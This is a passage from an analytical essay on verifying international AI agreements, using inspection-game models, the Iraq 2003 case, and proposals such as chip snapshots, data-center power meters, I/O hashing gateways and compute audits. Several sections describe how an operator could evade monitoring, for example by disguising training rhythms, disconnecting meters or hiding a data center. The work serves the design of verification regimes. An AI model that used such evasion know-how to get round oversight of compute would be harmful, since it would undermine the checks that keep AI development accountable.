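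In equilibrium, the rival has to cheat often enough to make alarms worth acting on and inspections worth paying for. As before, inspecting a violation improves the inspector's outcome by d(sL − K) on average. If there is no violation, an inspection now leads with probability f to a mistaken attack, which costs K + W. The inspector is indifferent about inspecting when

q·d·(sL − K) − (1 − q)·f·(K + W) = c, which gives **q = (c + f(K + W))/(d(sL − K) + f(K + W))**.

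The table uses the original inspection cost, c = 3, and a rival with g = b = 1. In the last column, the inspector commits in advance to an inspection rate and to attacking after every alarm.

| False alarm rate | Violation rate | Chance that an alarm is true | Inspector's expected loss | Expected loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 100% | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 87% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
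| 5% | 12.1% | 71% | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 17.7% | 66% | 17.7 | 8.1 |

A false alarm rate of 5 percent more than doubles the violation rate, even though each inspection is still just as likely to detect a violation. False alarms make the inspector warier of acting on an alarm, so the rival can violate more often.

Commitment solves this problem, but it means that every attack hits a rival that kept the rule. A rival that is certain every alarm will bring an attack complies, so every alarm is false. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the inspector would make such an attack in about 3.6 percent of periods, which gives a 30 percent chance of at least one over ten periods. The inspector's leaders would know each time that the rival was almost certainly innocent, so it is hard to believe that they would give the order, or that a rival would expect them to.

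False alarms also reduce the reward for complying. Suppose that mistaken sabotage costs a compliant party the same b that a violator would lose. If every false alarm led to successful sabotage, complying would be worth −f·b instead of zero, and the required chance of stopping a violation would rise from g/(g + b) to

**(g + f·b)/(g + b)**.

With g = b and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the share of violations the inspector must stop rises only slightly, from 50 to 52.5 percent. The increase is larger when sabotage is harsher. If b is nine times g, the share rises from 10 to 14.5 percent, and however harsh the sabotage, it stays above f, the chance that a compliant party is sabotaged. The risk also accumulates over time. A compliant party that faced a 5 percent risk every month would have a 46 percent chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year. With g = b, the inspector would then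 have to stop 73 percent of violations over the year to make complying worthwhile.

### When better evidence weakens a threat

Cyberattacks raise the same problem, because the victim often doesn't know who attacked it or even whether anyone did. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered that hackers were taking data from its networks while it prepared for possible military action against Iraq. It suspected Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

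Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), who recount this case in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender facing one or more possible attackers. The defender receives an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty party and loses by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough. Each attacker weighs its gain from attacking against how much an attack would raise its risk of retaliation above the risk it already runs from false alarms. The attackers know how good the defender's information is.

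In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because it makes the defender more willing to act on a signal and increases the difference in risk between attacking and not attacking. Better detection also strengthens deterrence, provided that it doesn't change how well the defender can tell one attacker from another, but some improvements in evidence weaken it.

In one example, the United States faces a single attacker, North Korea, whose gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 percent sure that North Korea attacked. A suspicious signal, such as traffic from North Korean servers, appears after three quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, so half of the signals follow an attack, and the United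 States retaliates after two thirds of the signals.

American analysts then learn to recognize a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but this happens too seldom to deter attacks. A suspicious signal without the snippet is now weaker evidence against North Korea, because a North Korean attack might have contained it. The United States therefore retaliates after only a third of such signals, and North Korea attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter.

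With the same payoffs, the attack rate would climb to almost three eighths as the analysts got better at finding the snippet. Once they found it in more than a third of attacks, retaliating on that evidence alone would be enough to stop the attacks. Similarly, a state watching a rival's AI project might start to distrust satellite images if it recruited a source inside the laboratory who could sometimes confirm a violation but had not confirmed what the images showed.

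Better detection can also backfire if it makes attackers harder to tell apart. Baliga and colleagues imagine Iran facing possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliating only if it is 75 percent sure who was responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate against Saudi Arabia, which therefore attacks more often. That makes Iran less sure about Israel too, until it retaliates against neither and both attack at every opportunity. A threat of sabotage against several countries or companies could fail in the same way if the threatening state found a hidden project and couldn't tell whose it was.

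In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a less destructive one can weaken it, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use the weaker weapon instead of the stronger one. This is relevant to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states start with mild covert sabotage and escalate in steps.

Suppose the inspector in the sabotage example could also corrupt a training run. This works half the time (s = 0.5) and lowers the inspector's payoff by 5, plus another 10 if the rival is innocent. The inspector would use this milder option once it believed the chance of a violation was above 15/60, or 25 percent, so it could act on the alarm that was too weak before. But it would also choose the milder option at beliefs between 57 and 81 percent, where it would otherwise have used the stronger attack. Even with constant inspection, the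 milder option stops only 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent, of violations, which is too few to deter a rival with g = b. The rival could therefore cheat more often before an alarm led to the stronger attack.

This doesn't mean a state should rely on missiles. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would always be willing to retaliate against a party it knew to be guilty, so a harsher weapon has no downside except when used in error. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data center could have a high K even if the rival was guilty.

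Their results on commitment also suggest a more sensible promise than attacking after every alarm. If the defender can commit in advance, all attackers attack less often, and the defender does best by promising more retaliation after at least some signals. But it may do best by promising less after ambiguous signals, because those are more likely to be false alarms once the threat has deterred most attacks. A state threatening sabotage could similarly reserve its harshest response for evidence that an innocent project would almost never produce. Its deterrent would then depend on how often a real violation produced such evidence.

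### Attacking when nothing has been found

A state can also attack by mistake when there has been no alarm. If monitoring often misses violations, finding nothing is only weak evidence that the rival is innocent.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can secretly invest in weapons and a rival that would lose power if the weapons were built. If the investment were perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war would deter it, and there would be peace. If the investment may stay hidden, the first state is tempted to present its new weapons as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

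In the model, the rival detects a real investment with some probability and never gets a false alarm. Debs and Monteiro's appendix gives formulas for how often each side takes a risk. For illustration, let the shift in power be worth 1, the total cost of a war be 0.25 and the cost of arming be 0.3.

| Chance of detecting arming | How often the state arms | Chance of attack when nothing is detected | Overall chance of war | Share of wars against a state that had not armed |
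|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| 60% | 45% | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| More than 70% | Never | 0 | 0 | – |

Better detection here reduces both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. When detection is above 70 percent, arming is no longer worthwhile, and the rival can trust that the state has not armed.

If the total cost of war instead falls from 0.25 to 0.1 while detection stays at 50 percent, the state arms only 18 percent of the time, but 72 percent of wars are mistaken. The rival attacks on weaker suspicion, so it more often attacks a state that has not armed. A low-cost, reliable way to sabotage AI projects could have the same effect, and might well appeal most to states with poor intelligence about their rivals.

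The model does assume that a state which stays unarmed gains nothing from peace, because its rival offers it only as much as it could get by fighting. A state with more to lose from a war would be less tempted to arm, so a generous agreement might prevent some of these wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on shifts in the balance of power, argues more generally that existing models predict too much war. They assume that states know how power will shift, whereas real states must estimate this from past and present capabilities. Allowing for that uncertainty makes peace more likely.

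Suspicion can also grow over time. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), one state watches another's nuclear program over many periods. If the two cannot reach a deal, the watching state attacks once the program seems close to success. It may wait too long and be surprised when the program succeeds, or it may launch a "mistaken" preventive war against a program that was less advanced than it thought.

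The program has two stages. In each period it moves from the first stage to the second with probability ε, and a second-stage program produces a weapon with probability λ. The watching state occasionally learns which stage the program is in. Bas and Coe show that after i periods without such news, its estimate of the chance that the program has reached the second stage is

**R/(1 + R)**, where R = ε(α + α² + … + αⁱ) and α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε).

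If each period is a month, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the estimate reaches 42 percent after six months without news, 58 percent after ten and 83 percent after two years. A state that attacks when its estimate reaches 57 percent would do so after ten months, even though nothing had happened to make it more suspicious. About 42 percent of the time, the program would still be in its first stage.

Reliable news that the program is still in its first stage returns the estimate to zero. Monitoring can therefore prevent an attack by showing that a rival has not made progress, which is a different task from catching a violation. If such news has a 10 percent chance of arriving each month, the chance of going ten months without any is about 35 percent, compared with about 3 percent if the monthly chance is 30 percent.

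If the second stage is usually short, the estimate stops rising. With λ = 0.2, it never exceeds 44 percent, because a program in its second stage would probably have produced a weapon by now. This assumes that everyone learns immediately when the program succeeds. That is reasonable for a nuclear test, but a laboratory might be able to hide a far more capable AI system, in which case a lack of news would not be reassuring.

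In later work, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to make nonproliferation deals either early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The threat of immediate conflict can enforce a late deal, but the deal has to be more generous. A state that expects a late deal will refuse an early one and continue its program. If AI followed the same pattern, a threat of sabotage near the threshold could encourage a rival to approach that threshold to get better terms.

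### Iraq in 2003

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was again trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors had returned in November 2002. Shortly before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. After the invasion, an American-led search found no weapons stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

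Debs and Monteiro apply their model to this war. A search that finds nothing should lower suspicion, but not by much if it could easily have missed something. In the first row of the table above, the rival starts with a 40 percent suspicion and has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation. If it detects nothing, its suspicion falls only to 25 percent, which is just high enough to make an attack worthwhile. Inspectors had missed Iraq's secret program before 1991, which gave Washington some reason to doubt them when they reported no violation in 2003.

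The decision also depended on how American leaders judged the costs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they feared an Iraqi weapon more than before, and many of them expected a short war. In the attack rule, these beliefs correspond to a high L and a low K. With L = 100, s = 0.95 and both K and W at 5, a state needs to be only 10 percent sure to attack. If K and W were really 60 each, it should have required 77 percent. The war and the occupation killed about 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis. American leaders therefore misjudged the costs of war as well as Iraq's weapons, and a state planning to sabotage an AI project could just as easily underestimate the retaliation.

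The invasion also showed other governments that a state could give up its nuclear program and still be punished for having one. The f·b term in the condition for compliance represents this risk, which affects every later threat the invading state makes.

Political scientists disagree about how much of this the models explain. David Lake, who wrote a response to Debs and Monteiro's account, had argued earlier that the main information failures came from biased thinking on both sides rather than from one side deliberately misleading the other. Others doubt that weapons were the main reason for the war. If they are right, a model of how states estimate each other's weapons would explain little.

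The model fits a government that knows it is unsure and attacks because it cannot take the risk. Some American officials reasoned this way. But in October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and officials often treated the inspectors' failure to find them as a sign of Iraqi deception. That is closer to Lake's explanation, because a government weighing the evidence properly would have become less suspicious, if only slightly, each time a search found nothing.

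If uncertainty caused the war, inspections more likely to find a hidden program could have prevented it. If biased judgment caused it, better inspections would have helped only if leaders had been willing to believe the results. By March 2003 the IAEA's inspectors had reached the right conclusion about Iraq's nuclear program, and the invasion began within two weeks of their report.

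## Checking what declared data centers are doing

Inspectors at an AI data center have to find out what the chips are computing, because the same chips can serve customers and later train a forbidden model. Checking that no chips are missing is not enough, as it might be for the material in a plutonium store. Researchers have proposed several ways to check the computations on declared compute, meaning the chips that a party has reported and opened to monitoring. Most of these methods are still designs, and the error rates come from simulations and small experiments.

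### Snapshots of a model in training

Much of this work goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a scheme in three parts. The first part takes place on the chip, which holds some of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory during training. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies these weights and records a hash of them, a short code that would differ for any other data. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew them could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

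In the second part, the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. For every recorded hash, the developer has to provide the transcript of the run that led to those weights. The two sides then check, without repeating the whole run, that the training it describes would have produced them. In the third part, governments track chips from the factory onward so that inspectors have a complete list. Inspectors pick chips from it at random, confirm the serial numbers, read the logs and look for signs of tampering. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage.

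The number of chips to check follows from the same reasoning as the number of plutonium cans. Let φ be the share of the owner's chips that take part in a forbidden run. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, a participating chip has at least one from the past 30 days with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent. One random check therefore finds evidence with probability 0.95φ, and a 90 percent chance of finding some takes

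**n = ln(0.1)/ln(1 − 0.95φ)**, or about 2.4/φ checks

over the length of the run. A shorter run needs more chips at once, so fewer checks would catch it, but the inspector also has less time to make them. The number of checks per year stays about the same. Shavit's figures assume Nvidia H100 chips:

| Size of the forbidden run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in a year | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
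|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | 58 |

Large training runs are easy to catch because they use so many chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

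These numbers depend on some demanding assumptions. The inspector needs a complete list of chips, and a government that could spread one run over several companies has to count as a single owner. The chips need security features that many existing ones lack. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because chips do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit had no reliable way to specify which jobs a chip should record. The 90 percent figure applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit can't show a violation.

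The main difficulty for a threat of sabotage is time. The scheme aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, but all of Colossus 2 could pass 10^26 FLOP in under three days. Shavit proposes setting the limit at a fraction of the run size that matters and sampling continuously. This works if the dangerous run is long, but a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many checks.

### Six layers of verification

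Inspectors need to know that declared work is what the owner says it is and obeys the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work on known or hidden chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that are meant to be independent, each of which could in principle establish all of this alone.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
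|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps traces of what it runs | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs suitable devices, methods of analysis and trusted computers |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted chips rerun some of the declared work | Needs the same, plus tamper-proof enclosures |
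| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Needs little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Already exists and may need no agreement |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the first three layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Nobody knows how well the last three would work, because that depends on how many people a violator has to involve and how loyal they are.

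Several weak layers can together detect most violations. Suppose three layers would each detect a violation 30 percent of the time. If they fail independently, at least one would detect it 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), just above the 62.5 percent that the rival in the original sabotage example required. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the staff are loyal, so their failures are correlated. More layers also mean more false alarms. Three independent layers with a false alarm rate of 5 percent each would produce at least one false alarm in 14 percent of periods.

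According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to make sure that none leave the building. Chips could later report their own location by answering messages from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometers from the server. Inspectors would not have to travel to check the location, and the chip could reveal only roughly where it is. But the reply proves the chip's location only if nobody has extracted the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself.

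Inspectors could check what the chips are doing if the owner kept a register of every job. They would rerun a sample of the jobs, confirm that the results match, and add up the chip-hours. If the registered jobs account for almost all the hours available, too few are left for a forbidden run. The reruns would have to happen in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak the owner's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

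Another of their mechanisms makes a violation harder instead of detecting it. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer written questions send out very little. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. It becomes less effective as developers learn to train models over slow connections.

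The most ambitious mechanism is a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work the owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other mechanisms to need years of research, although fuller access for inspectors can often replace missing technology.

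The tools were still not ready two years later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, offers a first high-level design and invites readers to look for flaws in it before anyone tests it against attacks in a laboratory. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that countries agreeing to a training pause now would probably have to switch off their data centers, and would use inspectors and satellites to check on each other. Confirming that a data center is off is easier than confirming what it is computing, but switching it off would also stop ordinary AI services, so the treaty would cost both sides far more.

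### Recognizing training by its use of electricity

When thousands of chips train a large model, they calculate at high power, then pause to exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that serve customers draw power less regularly, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could detect the training pattern. If the inspector controls the meter, the owner can't forge its readings.

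The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because one slow chip delays all the others. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. They applied it to five-minute stretches of simulated power data, in which the data center either trained a large model or served customers, with some smaller training jobs in the background. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected at least 96 percent of training by an operator who didn't try to hide it. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

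They then simulated an operator who knew exactly how the detector worked and tried eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in all. The detector still caught at least 95 percent of training at 43 of those settings. Only an extremely irregular training schedule hid much of the training, and the strongest version concealed 73 percent of five-minute stretches.

But a violator has to stay hidden for much longer than five minutes. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, an inspector who combined the evidence over time would catch 44 percent of these best-hidden runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Almost all of the remaining runs would escape this test no matter how long it continued.

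Hiding also takes more compute. In a small experiment with real training, the same strategy needed 93 percent more to produce an equally good model, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. If that held for large models, a 12-week run would take about 22 or 23 weeks, so even a violator who hid successfully would give the other side nearly twice as long to discover the project in some other way.

The main weakness is that all the power data came from a model. The model simulates training based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised its simulation of ordinary service themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Companies keep measurements of whole data centers private. The detector also responds to a rhythm in the power draw, whatever causes it, so some bulk processing by a compliant operator could trigger it. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw could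 hide the rhythm, and operators may install it anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors could respond by putting a second meter behind that equipment.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips do nothing but run permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. A power meter could help with the first check, and so help enforce a complete ban on large-scale training. But if the sabotage threshold is a certain amount of training compute, the inspector also has to know how much training took place, and total energy use gives only a loose bound on that.

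### A sensor on each chip

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) made real measurements on a much smaller scale, with a sensor clamped around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Earlier researchers had used labeled examples to teach software to recognize training. The software was 97 or 98 percent accurate, but in one case detection fell to 43 percent against a disguise it had not seen before. Kimpson instead recorded only the declared work, so that the monitor would flag anything that looked different.

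Over 23.4 hours of recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

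One event is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 100,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because a large secret run would set off thousands of monitors together. This would work only if false alarms on different chips did not also coincide.

Kimpson did not test whether an operator could beat this monitor by tailoring the disguise to it. The most vulnerable part is the recording of declared work. If the operator has secretly included training in that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Leaving out some kind of permitted work is easier to notice, because the monitor then raises constant false alarms. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but this exposes only some contaminated recordings. The experiment also used one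 chip and a very small model, so it doesn't show how the method would perform in a data center.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A violator usually wants to take the results of a secret project out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a gateway on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector, who learns nothing about the contents. The owner must keep the original data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner delivers the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that the results agree.

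Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because simple optical splitters give each side a copy of what passes through. The owner can therefore confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. The gateway also standardizes the timing and technical labels of messages, because an operator could otherwise hide information in them.

If a fraction x of the records is false, k random challenges expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing one. Unlike in the case of the plutonium store, the total doesn't matter, because the calculation fixes the fraction of false records rather than their number. But a violator who needs to falsify only one record in 100,000 would face a 3 percent risk of exposure from the same 3,200 challenges.

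The 96 percent is therefore the statistical power of a sampling plan, not an experimental result. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they point out that its components exist and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They call for specialists to attack the design.

They also point out that rerunning a model does not always reproduce its output exactly, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. In the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a site with 200,000 chips in under three days. Better methods for making AI output exactly reproducible would reduce this leak, and some developers already use them.

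A more basic limit is that the gateway does not capture work that stays inside the data center. This matters for an intelligence recursion, because AI systems that designed and trained their successors in the same data center might have nothing to send out until the project was complete, and by then the response window could be closed. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the connections between chips, which would capture the work itself.

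### Auditing how a company uses its chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is a proposal for AI companies that want to prove they are slowing down, and it starts from a company's own records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues for such records because almost any limit on AI research fails if a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring.

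To account for its computing, the company first logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, who started it, and the code and data or the model involved. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In the example disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to research on capabilities and 19 percent to serving customers. A company that was slowing down might promise to keep the research share below 15 percent.

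This is the only one of the 2026 proposals that directly monitors how research is done. The log links each research job to any AI agent that started it. An auditor could use this to see whether AI systems were running the research by themselves, which a power meter can't show. However, the categories are hard to define, and Dean and Larsen admit there are many borderline cases.

Larsen and Dean (2026) consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This estimate comes from reasoning, and no auditor has yet tried the method against a company that was hiding something. In their post on the AI Futures Project's blog, they say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

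An error of 6 percent, though small for a company's accounts, is large for a sabotage threshold. If it means that 6 percent of compute could escape notice, a company with as many chips as Colossus 2 could hide the equivalent of about 67,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, these would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks and one of 10^27 in 14 months. The audit could therefore support a fairly high threshold or a limit on a company's overall pace, but not a rule against any single run of 10^26 FLOP.

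The proposal also relies on legal penalties for false disclosures. These might deter a company's executives, but they would do little if the government that enforces them were behind the secret project, as it could well be in a contest between states.

### Continuous monitoring in the inspection game

Chip sensors, network taps and reruns mainly raise the detection probability d. A power meter can also raise d, but its bigger advantage is a low inspection cost c, because it costs little to run once installed. Location reporting also lowers c by replacing some visits to count chips. Limits on the connections between chips reduce the violator's gain g by making a violation slower and less rewarding.

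Suppose that the inspector in the sabotage example uses a power meter, that a period lasts one month, and that the meter costs 0.3 a month, a tenth of the original cost of an inspection. The value of d is 0.87, from the simulated runs that were hardest to detect. The inspector would probably have to restart the test every day, because a test that had accumulated months of evidence of compliance would be slow to react to a new violation. A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent a day then becomes about 3 percent a month. As before, sabotage lowers the inspector's payoff by 20, and by another 60 if the rival was innocent. The other figures are also unchanged.

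| Monitoring | Detection probability | False alarm rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inspections (c = 3) | 90% | 0 | 5.6% |
| Power meter, if it never gave false alarms | 87% | 0 | 0.6% |
| Power meter with daily tests | 87% | 3% | 4.9% |
| Power meter, with a visit after each alarm | 78% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The cheap meter would cut violations to about a tenth of their original rate if there were no false alarms, but false alarms remove most of that benefit. Once monitoring is cheap, the risk of attacking an innocent rival matters more than the cost of monitoring, so inspectors gain more from reducing false alarms than from even cheaper meters.

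In the last row, an alarm leads to a visit instead of an attack. The visit costs 3, confirms 90 percent of real violations and wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. (These figures are invented.) Detection falls a little, but violations fall to 1.4 percent because the inspector can trust a confirmed alarm. Being able to visit is a major advantage of having access, since a state that relies on satellites and spies can't ask to look inside after an alarm. The visit must take place within the response window, which is easier if the inspectors are already in the country.

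Continuous monitoring also changes what random visits are for. In Dresher's game, an inspection could not detect an earlier violation, so a violator could wait until the inspectors had used up their visits. Snapshots, hashes and job records remain available afterwards, so a violator cannot find a safe month by waiting. Inspectors still need to choose at random which chips to open, which records to challenge and which jobs to rerun. They also need to visit unannounced to check that the meters are intact and the chips are still there.

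A meter that both sides can see also helps with commitment. The rival can confirm for itself that the meter is connected, and the inspector saves almost nothing by ignoring the readings, as with a satellite already in orbit.

The owner can also disconnect the meter. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, so on that view disconnecting the meter would alert the inspector. But the inspector would have little time to respond. In Gan's main example, a follower that broke out at the start of a pause needed 12 months to catch up. An operator with a site like Colossus 2 and everything prepared could disconnect the meters and pass 10^26 FLOP within a week.

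## Finding compute that has not been declared

Power meters, chip sensors and audits cover only the chips that inspectors know about. A state that wanted to train a forbidden AI model could use a secret data center instead, as Iraq used undeclared nuclear facilities before 1991. Monitoring declared compute therefore deters such a state only to the extent that inspectors can also find undeclared compute.

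The search matters even more to a state without an inspection agreement, because then its rival has declared nothing.

### How visibility falls with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to conceal them. Detection gets much harder below that size, mainly because smaller sites have less distinctive cooling equipment for a satellite to photograph.

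| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to complete 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 79 years |

The last column assumes, as before, that chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

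The best test of the 10-megawatt figure comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, which tries to recognize data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below. But the sample had only four smaller sites, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, and none between 3.2 and 10. A classifier that finds 53 percent of sites as small as those four would still miss all four 5 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

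Epoch AI's public database of data centers gives some idea of what outsiders can find. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. (Koopmanschap and Barten cite an older figure of 15 percent of chips.) The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States. It recognizes a data center by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, but it often learns where to look from news reports, building permits and company announcements, which a secret project would try to avoid. Even without secrecy, it expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

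Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not always distinguish data centers from factories. Infrared images can help identify a data center, because one in constant use stays at nearly the same temperature all day.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who actively conceals a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month and one of 10^27 in less than ten months. A hidden site might therefore complete runs as large as those that most proposed thresholds are meant to catch.

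Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined hiding a site on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would be very hard. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 chips, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule under water. Teague and colleagues consider a seabed site less likely than a hidden site on land. They found that satellites would be most useful during construction, because few shipyards can make the capsules and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Once the site was running, its heat would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water.

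Construction is also a good time to look for undeclared compute on land. A state that misses it has to pick out the finished building from many others, and may already have little time to respond.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another approach is to trace where the chips went. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China in general and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

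The limit is very loose, since a cluster of a million H100s would be nearly as large as Colossus 2. The ledger, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, is also an estimate based on company disclosures and the work of outside analysts, and a 5 percent error in the total would amount to another million chips. It tracks who owns the chips, but a chip's location and use can remain unknown even when its owner is known, and most leading AI developers use chips that belong to somebody else.

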